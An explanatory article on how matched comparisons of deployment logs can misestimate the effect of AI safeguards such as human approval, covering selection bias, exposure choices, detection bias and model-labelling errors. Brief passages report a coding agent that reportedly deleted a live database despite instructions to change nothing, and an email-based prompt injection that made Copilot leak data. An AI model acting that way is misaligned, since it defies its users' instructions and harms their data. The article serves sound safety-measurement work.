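# Comparing AI incident rates with and without a safeguard: how matching works and how developers' unrecorded choices bias it

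## What the comparison tries to estimate

An artificial intelligence (AI) safeguard is a measure for preventing harm while a system is running, such as a filter that blocks certain actions or a rule that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. Developers who build products on AI models can often choose which safeguards to use, so some turn a given safeguard on and others leave it off. Both groups collect logs of what their systems do. An easy way to check whether the safeguard works is to find systems with and without it that look alike in the logs, then compare how often something goes wrong. Statisticians call this a matched comparison, and medical researchers and economists have long used it when they could not run an experiment. Its main weakness is that many of the reasons developers have for using or not using a safeguard are missing from the logs.

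For example, an online shop might run a customer service agent, a program in which a language model answers customers and can also act for them, such as by cancelling an order. OpenAI's developer documentation uses an order-cancelling tool to show how approval works. When the agent tries to cancel an order, the run pauses until a person accepts or rejects the step. A developer who is content to let the agent act alone can leave out the approval requirement.

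A deployment is an agent that one developer sets up for one use, with its own settings. It is protected if the safeguard is on and unprotected if it is off. An incident is a harmful event of a kind that the analyst defines before examining the data, here the cancellation of an order that the customer wanted to keep. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for an incident, such as the number of sessions.

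Suppose that over a month of equal use 2% of the protected shops have an incident and 4% of the unprotected ones do. The risk ratio is then 0.5. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, writes it as

RR = pr(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / pr(Y = 1 | Z = 0)

where Y is 1 for a deployment that has an incident and 0 for one that does not, Z is 1 with the safeguard on and 0 with it off, and the upright bar means "among those with". A ratio below 1 means fewer incidents with the safeguard. So far, though, the number only describes two groups of shops, which different people run for different purposes, and approval may be the least of the differences between them.

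### Potential outcomes

Suppose a protected shop had no incident in March. A staff member may have stopped a bad cancellation, or there may have been none to stop. The answer depends on whether the same shop would have had an incident that month with approval off, which no one can observe.

In the standard notation, Y(1) is the outcome a deployment would have with the safeguard on, and Y(0) is the outcome it would have with the safeguard off. Jerzy Neyman introduced this notation in 1923, and Rubin (1974) extended it to studies without random assignment in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. The effect of the safeguard on one deployment is Y(1) − Y(0), which equals −1 if the safeguard prevents an incident, 0 if it changes nothing, and 1 if it causes an incident.

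Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same deployment over the same period. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it. The first is to assume that conditions stay the same, as anyone who flicks a light switch assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. A shop that turns approval on in April and uses March to estimate what April would have been like without it makes the same kind of assumption, but with much less justification, since customers, stock and the underlying model may all have changed. The second, statistical approach estimates an average over many deployments, using some to learn about Y(1) and others to learn about Y(0). Matched comparisons take this approach. Holland noted that both approaches rely on assumptions that are usually untestable.

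An average needs a population. The natural one here is the protected deployments themselves, and the quantity is the average effect on the protected:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1]

where E stands for the average. It is the difference between what happened to the protected deployments and what would have happened to the same deployments without the safeguard. Divide the two averages instead of subtracting them and the result is the true risk ratio for the protected. The logs contain the first average, E[Y(1) | Z = 1]. The other, E[Y(0) | Z = 1], is missing for every protected deployment, and the whole difficulty of the method lies in finding a stand-in for it.

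One could instead ask about the average effect across all deployments, protected and unprotected, which would be the right question for a platform that wants to make the safeguard compulsory. Stuart (2010), in the review *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, notes that the choice depends partly on the question being studied and partly on the available data. The two averages are equal when the safeguard has the same average effect in protected and unprotected deployments, even if the effect varies from one deployment to the next. They differ when, for instance, developers adopt the safeguard mainly where it helps most. Stuart adds that analysts who report relative risks need to take particular care with variation in the effect.

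The notation relies on two conditions that AI deployments can easily break. First, one deployment's outcome must not depend on whether another has the safeguard. This fails if an attacker meets a filter at one shop and moves on to an unprotected shop, because the filter then raises the incident rate in the comparison group and looks better than it is. Second, "on" and "off" must each mean one thing. Requiring approval for every cancellation is a different safeguard from requiring it only for the first one in a session, and deployments labelled "off" seldom lack all other protection. In the forum thread *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, one developer of a refund agent for Shopify stores wanted to replace manual approval with a hard cap on each refund and an automatic pause after a run of errors. An analyst who classes that agent as "no approval"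 is comparing approval with the cap and pause, which answers a narrower question than whether approval prevents harm.

### Random assignment and voluntary adoption

If a coin flip decides which shops get approval, the missing average is easy to estimate. The flip doesn't depend on what a shop sells or how careless its customers are, so the protected and unprotected shops would, on average, have had the same incident rate with approval off. The unprotected shops did have it off, so their observed rate estimates the missing average, up to chance error. Formally, random assignment makes Z independent of the pair Y(1), Y(0). Ding stresses that this balances the potential outcomes themselves, and with them every cause of incidents, rather than only the features somebody recorded.

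When developers choose for themselves, the simple difference between the groups splits into two parts:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1] + {E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0]}

The first part on the right is the effect on the protected. The part in braces is selection bias, the gap in incident risk that would have separated the two groups even if nobody had used the safeguard. A coin makes it zero on average. Voluntary adoption does not, and there is good reason to expect a gap. OpenAI advises developers to have agents pass high-risk decisions such as large refunds to a person, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. Developers who follow the advice put approval where the danger is greatest, so the protected group starts out with the higher risk and the safeguard looks weaker than it is. (Cautious developers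 who protect everything and run safe products anyway would push the error the other way.)

Ding simulates 500 patients whom a treatment makes worse off by about 0.5 points on average, and changes only the rule for assigning the treatment. If a doctor knows how each patient would fare with and without treatment, and treats only those it will not harm, the treated group scores 2.17 points higher than the untreated group. The difference is −0.55, close to the truth, if the doctor assigns treatment by flipping a coin. No developer knows as much about a product as the first doctor knows about the patients, but knowing a little more than the analyst is enough to cause the same distortion.

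It also happens in real records, such as the kidney stone data that Charig and colleagues published in 1986 and Ding reworks. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive puncture in 83%. Yet surgery did better among patients with small stones, by 93% to 87%, and among patients with large stones, by 73% to 69%. The overall result reverses because large stones are harder to treat by either method, and 77% of the patients with large stones had surgery, against 24% of those with small ones. These data included stone size, and without it the remaining figures would have given no sign that the overall comparison ranked the treatments wrongly.

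Rubin (1972), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies*, concluded that researchers should randomise whenever possible, but that carefully controlled nonrandomised data are a reasonable and necessary resource in many cases. To establish what has to be controlled, and how completely, researchers must state their assumption precisely.

### What matching has to assume

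Write X for the covariates, the recorded features of a deployment such as its task, its model and the size of its customer. Matching sets protected deployments beside unprotected ones with the same or similar X. For this to recover the effect on the protected, adoption must be as good as random among deployments with the same record:

Y(0) ⫫ Z | X

The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of". Under this condition, once the analyst knows a deployment's covariates, learning that its developer switched the safeguard on gives no further information about how likely an incident would have been without the safeguard. Statisticians call this condition ignorability or unconfoundedness. It rules out unrecorded confounders, which are variables missing from X that affect both whether the safeguard is on and how likely an incident is.

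*The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) states a stronger version of this assumption that also covers Y(1), because it concerns the effect on everyone. For the effect on the protected, the half about Y(0) is enough. A developer may adopt approval because its staff are good at spotting bad cancellations. This doesn't bias the estimate as long as the quality of the staff is unrelated to how often the agent would go wrong without approval.

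Matching also needs comparable deployments in both groups, a condition that goes by the name of overlap:

pr(Z = 1 | X) < 1

This probability is the propensity score, the chance that a deployment has the safeguard on, given its covariates. If every agent that can refund more than $1,000 has approval on, the score for such agents is 1, and analysts have no unprotected agent from which to estimate what they would have done without it. Agents that never have approval don't cause this problem because analysts can leave them out. This is why, as *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2022) points out, analysts can sometimes estimate the effect on the treated when they can't estimate the effect on everyone.

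Given both conditions, the missing average has a formula:

E[Y(0) | Z = 1] = Σₓ E[Y | Z = 0, X = x] · pr(X = x | Z = 1)

For each kind of record x, we calculate the incident rate among unprotected deployments with that record. We then average these rates, weighting each by the share of protected deployments that have the same record. The logs contain all the data needed for this calculation.

Meeting one of these conditions makes the other harder to meet. Adding covariates makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but if the covariates predict adoption perfectly, there is no overlap. Some deployments with identical records must therefore still differ in adoption, and whether the comparison is biased depends on why they differ. For example, two shops may have the same model, tools and turnover, but only one requires approval. The comparison between them is sound if the reason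 is an engineer's habit or a default that nobody changed, but biased if the reason is a near miss last year that nobody logged, and the data look the same in both cases.

Rosenbaum and Rubin observed that analysts usually do not know whether ignorability holds outside a randomised trial, and Ding calls it "fundamentally untestable". Testing it would require comparing Y(0) between protected and unprotected deployments with the same record, but nobody can observe Y(0) for the protected deployments.

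### A hypothetical example

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 deployments have a safeguard and 10,000 do not. All 20,000 have the same value for every covariate in the logs, so an analyst can match them exactly on those covariates. Each deployment has the same exposure and at most one incident. Some deployments are hazardous, perhaps because their customers often give ambiguous instructions. The analyst does not know this, but the developers do, and they took it into account when deciding whether to use the safeguard. As a result, 60% of the protected deployments are hazardous, compared with only 20% of the unprotected ones. The safeguard halves the risk of an incident, from 5% to 2.5% in hazardous deployments and from 1% to 0.5% in the others.

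| | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous deployments | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Other deployments | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Expected incidents without the safeguard | 300 + 40 = 340 | 100 + 80 = 180 |
| Expected incidents with the safeguard | 150 + 20 = 170 | 50 + 40 = 90 |
| Incidents in the logs | 170 | 180 |

The analyst sees 170 incidents in the protected deployments and 180 in the unprotected ones, an observed risk ratio of 0.94. Without the safeguard, the protected deployments would have had 340 incidents, so their true ratio is 170/340, or 0.5. The safeguard prevents half of all incidents in this group but appears to prevent only about one in eighteen. If a company dropped it as not worth the staff time, incidents in the protected group would double.

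The formula for selection bias accounts for the whole error. The safeguard reduces the incident rate of protected deployments from 3.4% to 1.7%, a true effect of −1.7 percentage points. Without any safeguard, the protected group's rate would be 3.4% and the unprotected group's 1.8%, a gap of +1.6 points. Adding the two gives the −0.1 points in the logs. On the ratio scale, multiplying the true 0.5 by 340/180, about 1.89, gives the 0.94 in the logs. More data would not remove the bias. With ten million deployments in each group, the analyst would find 170,000 incidents against 180,000 and would estimate the biased difference very precisely.

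Recording whether each deployment was hazardous, in one extra column, would have been enough to estimate the safeguard's effect. Among hazardous deployments, the incident risk is 2.5% with the safeguard and 5% without it. Among the others, it is 0.5% and 1%, so the ratio is 0.5 in both cases. Hazardous deployments make up 60% of the protected group, so that group's average risk without the safeguard would have been 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%. Random assignment by coin flip would have worked equally well without the extra column. It would have put about 4,000 hazardous deployments in each group, with about 130 incidents in total in the protected group and 260 in the unprotected group.

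The analyst cannot find this error by studying the same logs more closely. Suppose instead that there were no hidden hazard, and that every deployment had a 1.8% risk of an incident without the safeguard and a 1.7% risk with it. The records would be identical, with 170 incidents with the safeguard and 180 without, but 0.94 would be the right answer. To choose between the two explanations, the analyst needs information from outside the logs about why developers switched the safeguard on, or at least a bound on how much their unrecorded reasons could matter.

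## Building an incident rate from deployment logs

The analyst in that example started with finished counts, 170 incidents against 180. A real agent log is a stream of timestamped events with no column for incidents and often none for the safeguard. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a fair example. According to its documentation, each event carries a session identifier, and most can be traced to the user prompt that triggered them. One event records the decision to allow or reject a tool call, which is a single action such as running a command or editing a file. Another records the result after the tool has run. The log omits the text of prompts unless an administrator enables it. To calculate a rate from these events, an analyst has to choose a unit, define an incident, count exposure, establish when the safeguard was in place and add covariates, and each of these choices can change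 the risk ratio.

### Units and exposure

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, suggest defining exposure with a four-part question: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For the online shop, the question might be how many customer sessions per month, among those in which the agent could cancel an order, ended in a cancellation the customer did not want. The second part of the question already excludes many sessions. A session about opening hours gives the agent no opportunity to make an unwanted cancellation, and an agent that handles mostly such sessions will have a low incident rate whether or not anyone approves its actions.

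Whether the rate counts incidents per session or per action matters just as much. For example, 500 protected shops and 500 unprotected shops might each handle 50,000 sessions in a month as a group, but the protected agents take 30 actions per session and the unprotected ones take 10.

| | Protected | Unprotected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 150 | 100 | |
| Shops with at least one incident | 90 of 500 | 80 of 500 | 1.13 |
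| Incidents per 1,000 sessions | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Incidents per 10,000 actions | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The same logs suggest that approval halves the incident rate per action but raises the rate per session by half. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the denominator defines the question. Here the choice of denominator depends on why the protected sessions are longer. If shops with long, complicated jobs tend to choose approval, the difference in length existed before the safeguard, and the analyst should compare rates per action or match on job length. But approval may itself lengthen sessions. An agent whose cancellation is rejected by a staff member may look up the order again, question the customer and try again. Dividing by the extra actions the safeguard causes makes it look better than it is. Counting sessions has a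 milder version of the same problem, since a customer who tires of waiting for approval may start a new one. The safest denominator is something the safeguard can hardly affect, such as the number of orders placed.

A small unit also makes the incident rate look more precise than it is. The table covers two million actions, but developers made only 1,000 decisions about approval, one per shop, and actions within a shop resemble each other. Confidence intervals therefore have to treat shops, rather than actions, as the independent observations.

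Deployment logs miss some exposure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety organisations, which estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because of early terminations and resets of the agents' environments. A gap of that size distorts a comparison little if it is the same in both groups, but it distorts it more if the safeguard terminates suspicious sessions, because the protected group then loses the records of its most dangerous work.

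### What counts as an incident

An analyst of deployment logs needs a rule for separating harm that occurred from harm that was only shown to be possible. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, makes a similar distinction. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, which the registry records as realised harm. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer, and the registry records the leak as a demonstrated capability.

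The rule is hard to apply to logs. A successful cancellation looks the same in the log whether or not the customer wanted it, so the analyst also needs complaints or reinstated orders from another system. In Claude Code, a rejected call leaves a decision event but no result event, so a search of results alone will miss it. In Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, an automatic classifier can decide whether a call goes ahead. According to Anthropic's documentation, Cowork denies the call if the classifier blocks it, gives no usable verdict, or cannot run. Even a recorded "block" can come from a check that failed partway, so counting every denial as a harm averted will include some technical faults.

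### Dating the safeguard and attaching covariates

Claude Code logs an event when a user changes the permission mode, with the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger, so an analyst can date that change to the second. The log shows less about other settings. When the software allows or rejects a tool call without asking anyone, the log records the source only as "config", whether the decision came from project settings, company policy, the permission mode or the tool being safe by nature.

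The date matters because the clock has to start at the same point for both groups. If a shop turns on approval in week nine of a thirteen-week quarter and an analyst counts it as protected for the whole quarter, its agent had to survive the first eight weeks to be in that group. Another shop may have planned to adopt approval too, but scrapped its agent after a disastrous cancellation in week three, so its incident counts against the unprotected group. Epidemiologists call the guaranteed eight weeks immortal time. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how large the distortion can be with a study by Kuehne and colleagues, who analysed a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways and compared hazard ratios, which measure how fast events occur in one group relative to another. The ratio was 0.56 with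 immortal time in the analysis, which suggested a large benefit, and 1.12 without it, which was compatible with the randomised trial.

Shops that have had approval for years pose a different problem, because shops where it worked badly may have dropped it or closed. Hansford and colleagues give the example of hormone replacement therapy. A study that compared existing users with non-users suggested that the therapy protected against heart disease, but a later trial found that it raised the risk. When Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the same observational data by comparing women who were just starting the therapy with women who were not, they found an increase similar to the trial's.

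To fix this for the shops, the analyst can start follow-up on the day a shop first turns on approval, pair it with a shop that has approval off that day, and track both from then on. The covariates should come from the weeks before that day. Session length measured afterwards may already be affected by the safeguard, and matching on it would then remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. The logs supply some covariates, such as the model, the tools and any team labels the organisation adds. If logging of prompt text is switched off, the analyst has to infer the task from the tools.

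### What Anthropic could see in 998,481 tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's direct access to traffic to study a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Claude models. Claude read each call in context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. It scored the risk of the action and the agent's independence from 1 to 10, and judged whether a person was involved. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand, so they validated the classifications on internal data where possible.

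By this method, 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so Anthropic regards 80% as an upper bound on the calls with direct human oversight.

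The figure is a share of calls, and the share of deployments could be very different. Suppose two protected deployments make 400 calls each and eight unprotected ones make 25 each. The protected deployments then account for 80% of the calls but only 20% of the deployments. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to long workflows, such as coding jobs with many edits to the same files. It could not correct for this by grouping calls into sessions, because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is a single product used overwhelmingly for programming.

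Two further gaps would bias a comparison of incidents. Anthropic sees the requests that reach its API but little of the customer's surrounding system. An agent that seems to act alone may send its output to a person who checks it before anything happens, so a protected deployment would be counted as unprotected. The classifier also could not separate real use from tests. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security evaluations, and it cannot tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered ever took place. If testers switch off an agent's protections before attacking it, every successful mock theft looks like an incident in an unprotected deployment, which makes safeguards look more effective than they are.

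The study measured how dangerous actions were using a risk score rather than a record of harm. To turn the study into a matched comparison, Anthropic would have to find out what happened after each call, and its customers hold most of that information.

### Why public databases rarely supply a denominator

People without access to logs can consult public collections of AI incidents. The largest problem with these is arithmetic. The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

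reports = exposure × incident rate × share of incidents reported

Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw incident counts mix how safe systems are, how widely they are used and how often their incidents are reported. If protected systems account for half as many reports as unprotected ones, they may be twice as safe or half as common, or their incidents may be half as likely to make the news. Usage figures for most kinds of AI harm do not exist or are not public. Mengesha and colleagues therefore rank the ways of estimating exposure, from direct measurement through combinations of partial sources to expert judgement, and recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

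Even the numerator can be unstable. A search of the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it found two entries for 2024, with one person harmed in each. For 2025 it found twelve, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 people harmed. Most entries concerned individual cases or safety tests, but a few were composite accounts covering large numbers of people.

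Self-driving cars are an exception because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and keeps records of the miles driven, which provide a real denominator. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used those miles for their study of autonomous vehicles in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They had no comparable records for deepfakes, so they estimated the number of installed tools from the stars that programmers had given eight software projects on GitHub, halving the weight of each star every two years. Stars give some indication of interest in the software, but very little of how many fake videos people make with it. Reporting delay adds another error. Vehicle incidents appeared in the AI Incident Database an average of 170 days after they happened, so the latest months look safer than they were, and any safeguard that developers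 adopted in those months looks more effective than it was.

The registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled covers only disclosed events, so it cannot show how much human approval reduces harm. Among its 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 8% of those about agents that needed human approval involved realised harm, against 54% for fully autonomous agents. The ratio of these shares, 0.15, does not mean that approval prevented 85% of harm, because both shares leave out safe deployments that nobody wrote about. The shares also depend heavily on how an event came to light. Across the whole registry, only 5 of the 285 records from responsible disclosures and research demonstrations involved realised harm, compared with 179 of the 202 from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker. The approval group contains just two records of those more harmful kinds, and the fully autonomous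 group contains 33. Kumar and colleagues say explicitly that the pattern does not identify an effect of autonomy, since they have neither a count of deployments nor matched systems.

American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but Lin and colleagues note that the reports are not adjusted for exposure and that companies differ in how much they learn about their own crashes. The operator usually has the best exposure data but also has an interest in the result. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the most direct way to get a denominator is still to work with the organisations that deploy the systems and use their audit data.

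### When the safeguard changes what people notice

Even when the data have a reliable denominator and accurate dates, a safeguard can change the number of recorded incidents without changing the harm, because many safeguards also monitor for incidents. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) defines surveillance bias, also known as detection bias, as a difference in the frequency of a condition that comes from how people detect it and not from the actual risk.

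Hospitals that scan more patients for blood clots in the veins find more clots. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) found that measured clot rates rose with the use of imaging. Hospitals with higher quality scores used drugs and other preventive measures more often, yet had worse clot rates even after adjustment for their patients' risks. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Mohan, Guru and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of patients who had received preventive drugs after severe head injuries, and found clots in 5.5% to 20.7% of them depending on how intensively clinicians had looked.

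Human approval has the same double role, because staff who review cancellations stop some bad ones and notice others that slipped through. In the next example, each group has the same number of sessions, and approval cuts the actual number of unwanted cancellations from 100 to 50. Shops without approval learn of 40% of their unwanted cancellations, all from customer complaints, while shops with approval learn of 80% because their staff find others during review.

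| What the analyst counts | Protected | Unprotected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unwanted cancellations (unknown to the analyst) | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Those the shop learns of | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Those the shop learns of, plus blocked attempts | 90 | 40 | 2.25 |
| Those that customers report | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the safeguard appears to have no benefit. The observed ratio equals the true ratio times the ratio of the detection rates, here 0.5 × 80/40 = 1. The bias is larger in the third row. Approval blocked 50 bad cancellations, and each left an entry in the log. If the analyst counts those entries as incidents, each cancellation the safeguard blocks raises the measured incident rate of the shops that use it. The unprotected shops have no such entries because nothing blocked the agent's attempts, so those attempts caused harm instead.

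Blocked attempts are near misses, and they help estimate how often an agent tries something harmful. They cannot be included in the incident count when only one group can produce them. Records of near misses are also scarce outside individual companies. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them.

The last row gives the right answer because it relies on customer complaints, which reveal incidents equally well in both groups. This holds only if customers are equally ready to complain in both groups and staff don't quietly reverse a cancellation before the customer notices. Such outside channels are not hard to find, since most publicly known incidents are discovered through them. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) analysed 480 AI incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24. An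 analyst can also apply the same detector to both groups' logs afterwards. With millions of sessions, that detector will usually be a language model.

### Errors in model-assigned labels

A model that labels sessions makes two kinds of mistake: it misses real incidents and it flags harmless sessions. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use a formula that relates the measured rate to the true one:

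measured rate = r·θ + f·(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true rate, r is the share of real incidents that the model flags, and f is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Because harmless sessions vastly outnumber incidents, f affects the total share of sessions flagged much more than r does. If the true rate is 0.1%, flagging just 0.1% of harmless sessions makes about half of all flags false.

Suppose the true rates are 100 incidents per 100,000 protected sessions and 200 per 100,000 unprotected ones, and the model finds 90% of them. It correctly flags 90 and 180 sessions. With f at 0.1%, it also flags about 100 harmless sessions in each group, for totals of 190 and 280. The ratio is then 0.68 instead of 0.5. Equal error rates therefore make the safeguard look less effective than it is, while unequal ones can bias the ratio in either direction. For example, the logs of protected sessions contain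 staff remarks about rejected actions, which a model might mistake for signs of an incident. If this raises f to 0.2% in that group, the model flags about 290 protected sessions and the ratio rises to 1.04. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in f thus makes a safeguard that prevents half of all incidents appear to have no benefit. For medical data, *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) likewise states that a model that detects adverse events must have the same error rate in the treatment and comparison groups, or the estimate is biased.

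If r and f are known, the formula can be solved for θ, which equals (measured rate − f) / (r − f). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that needs neither. People label a small random sample, and the analyst calculates how much the model's labels exceed theirs on average, then subtracts that excess from the model's overall rate. To compare safeguards, the analyst has to make this correction separately in each group. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), analyses that used uncorrected model labels reported nonexistent effects 30–38% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. One correction brought the rate back to 5% with only 100 human labels. Rare incidents need far more labels, since a random sample of 1,000 protected sessions in the example above would contain about one incident. For rare incidents, Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest sample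 risky items more often, then weight each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

The safeguard label may also be a model's guess, as it was in Anthropic's study. Suppose the incident risk is 1% with a safeguard and 2% without, but half of the deployments labelled "unprotected" have a human reviewer who doesn't appear in the model's data. The "unprotected" group's incident rate falls to 1.5%, and the ratio of the protected rate to the unprotected rate rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If these reviewers mostly belong to careful firms with a risk of 0.2%, the group's rate is 1.1% and the ratio is 0.91.

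*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) found this second, selective kind of error in real data. The study used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then estimated the difference in pay. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the on-site jobs as remote, so the usual check of reading a sample of flagged postings would have been reassuring. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid more than the ones it caught. The estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too small, and more data would not have helped, as with the hidden hazard.

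Farahat's remedy is to have people read records from both the flagged and the unflagged group without seeing the outcome. For safeguards, that means checking deployments labelled "protected" and "unprotected" with the incidents hidden. When a reader in the LinkedIn study could see the salary, their judgements of which jobs were remote varied with salary about three times as steeply as in blind reading, although Farahat calls that difference suggestive, not conclusive. Similarly, someone who knows that a session ended in a deleted database may be more likely to judge that it was unsupervised.

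## Why developers switch safeguards on, and what goes unrecorded

An accurate label tells the analyst that approval was on. It does not explain why, and the reason determines which way the comparison errs. The observed risk ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by this factor:

protected group's risk without the safeguard / unprotected group's risk without the safeguard

In the hypothetical example the factor was 1.89, which made the safeguard look weaker than it was. A factor below 1 would make it look stronger. Developers' reasons for switching a safeguard on can push the factor in either direction, and several of these reasons can apply within a single protected group.

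### A danger the developer judged privately

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents and asked them to rank the risks of their own products and explain the order. Many ranked risks by how bad the consequences would be. One, whose agent answers questions about credit cards, said that mistakes "are not tolerable for this product". Another had built an agent that asks for confirmation before it runs a deletion function. Nine of the 35 described agents as too new for their organisation to have established practices, so they relied largely on their own judgement.

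A log would show part of this, such as the tools an agent can call and perhaps the client's industry, but not what the developer had learned in testing or how much they trusted the system. Fourteen developers ranked risks partly by their confidence in the model, the tools and the architecture. One worried less about invented function calls because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". An analyst can look up which model that team used but has no record of the team's confidence in it.

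Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication, because the condition that leads a doctor to prescribe a drug also affects the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. Doctors are more likely to prescribe them to patients already prone to stomach bleeding, so the drugs can appear to cause bleeding. The review *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* covers 117 articles, 38 of which mention confounding by indication, more than any other specific form of confounding. A standard for reporting drug research, *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, notes that epidemiologists have called it "intractable". The size of the bias is hard to assess because it depends on each health professional's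 prognosis for each patient.

For safeguards, this route raises the risk ratio, possibly past 1. With the hidden hazard in the hypothetical example, a safeguard that prevented 40% of incidents would look harmful, with a risk ratio of 0.6 × 1.89, or 1.13.

The developer's judgement biases the comparison only if it helps predict incidents beyond what the record shows. If the developer who trusts larger models is wrong about them, that trust affects which systems get the safeguard but is unrelated to which ones have incidents, so it biases the comparison no more than a coin flip would.

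The bias also depends on whether developers fear frequent or severe harm. A furniture shop and a shop selling phone cases may receive unwanted cancellations equally often, but the furniture shop loses more from each one and so requires approval. The value of the goods does not bias the comparison if the analyst counts every unwanted cancellation, but if only losses above $500 count, nearly all the incidents will come from furniture shops and the safeguard will look weaker than it is.

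### Caution that brings other precautions

Some developers turn on approval because they are careful in general. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give coding agents, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. About half (50.5%) said they set limits before the agent starts, and 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop it while it works. These shares total almost 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must do both. One interviewee also relied on backups and on Git, which stores earlier versions of files, to recover from an agent's mistakes. The agent's log might contain the limits and the interruptions, but it would not normally include the backups.

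If developers who use a safeguard also tend to take precautions that nobody records, the safeguard will look more effective than it is. Suppose developers who require approval also take unrecorded precautions that cut their incidents by 40%. The estimated risk ratio for approval would then be 0.6 rather than 1 if approval had no effect, and 0.3 rather than 0.5 if it halved the risk.

Epidemiologists call this healthy user bias, and research on vaccines shows how large it can be. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes a study of nearly seven million people in which those who had an mRNA vaccine were much less likely to die of causes other than COVID-19, with adjusted hazard ratios from 0.38 to 0.48. A COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to more than halve deaths from everything else, so most of the gap probably reflects who chose to be vaccinated. The researchers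 could adjust only for differences they could measure, and *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* points out that routine medical records are often incomplete on lifestyle, whether patients take their medicines as prescribed, and what they buy without a prescription. An agent's log is similarly incomplete on its developer's habits.

The estimate of 0.3 describes how much better careful shops do, with their whole set of precautions, than other shops do. But it overstates what a platform would gain by making approval compulsory, because the careless shops would add only approval, without the backups or the habit of checking.

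Precautions can also replace one another, which reverses the bias. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble, although it notes that experienced users may also have harder tasks. If users watch many of the sessions they run on automatic approval, those sessions are safer than they would be unwatched, and approving each step looks less useful than it would be for users who neither approve nor watch.

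### An incident that prompted adoption

Developers often add a restriction because something has already gone wrong. One of the developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) took away an agent's permission to write files after it had repeatedly made changes he did not want. (Firms often adopt security measures after a cyberattack in much the same way.)

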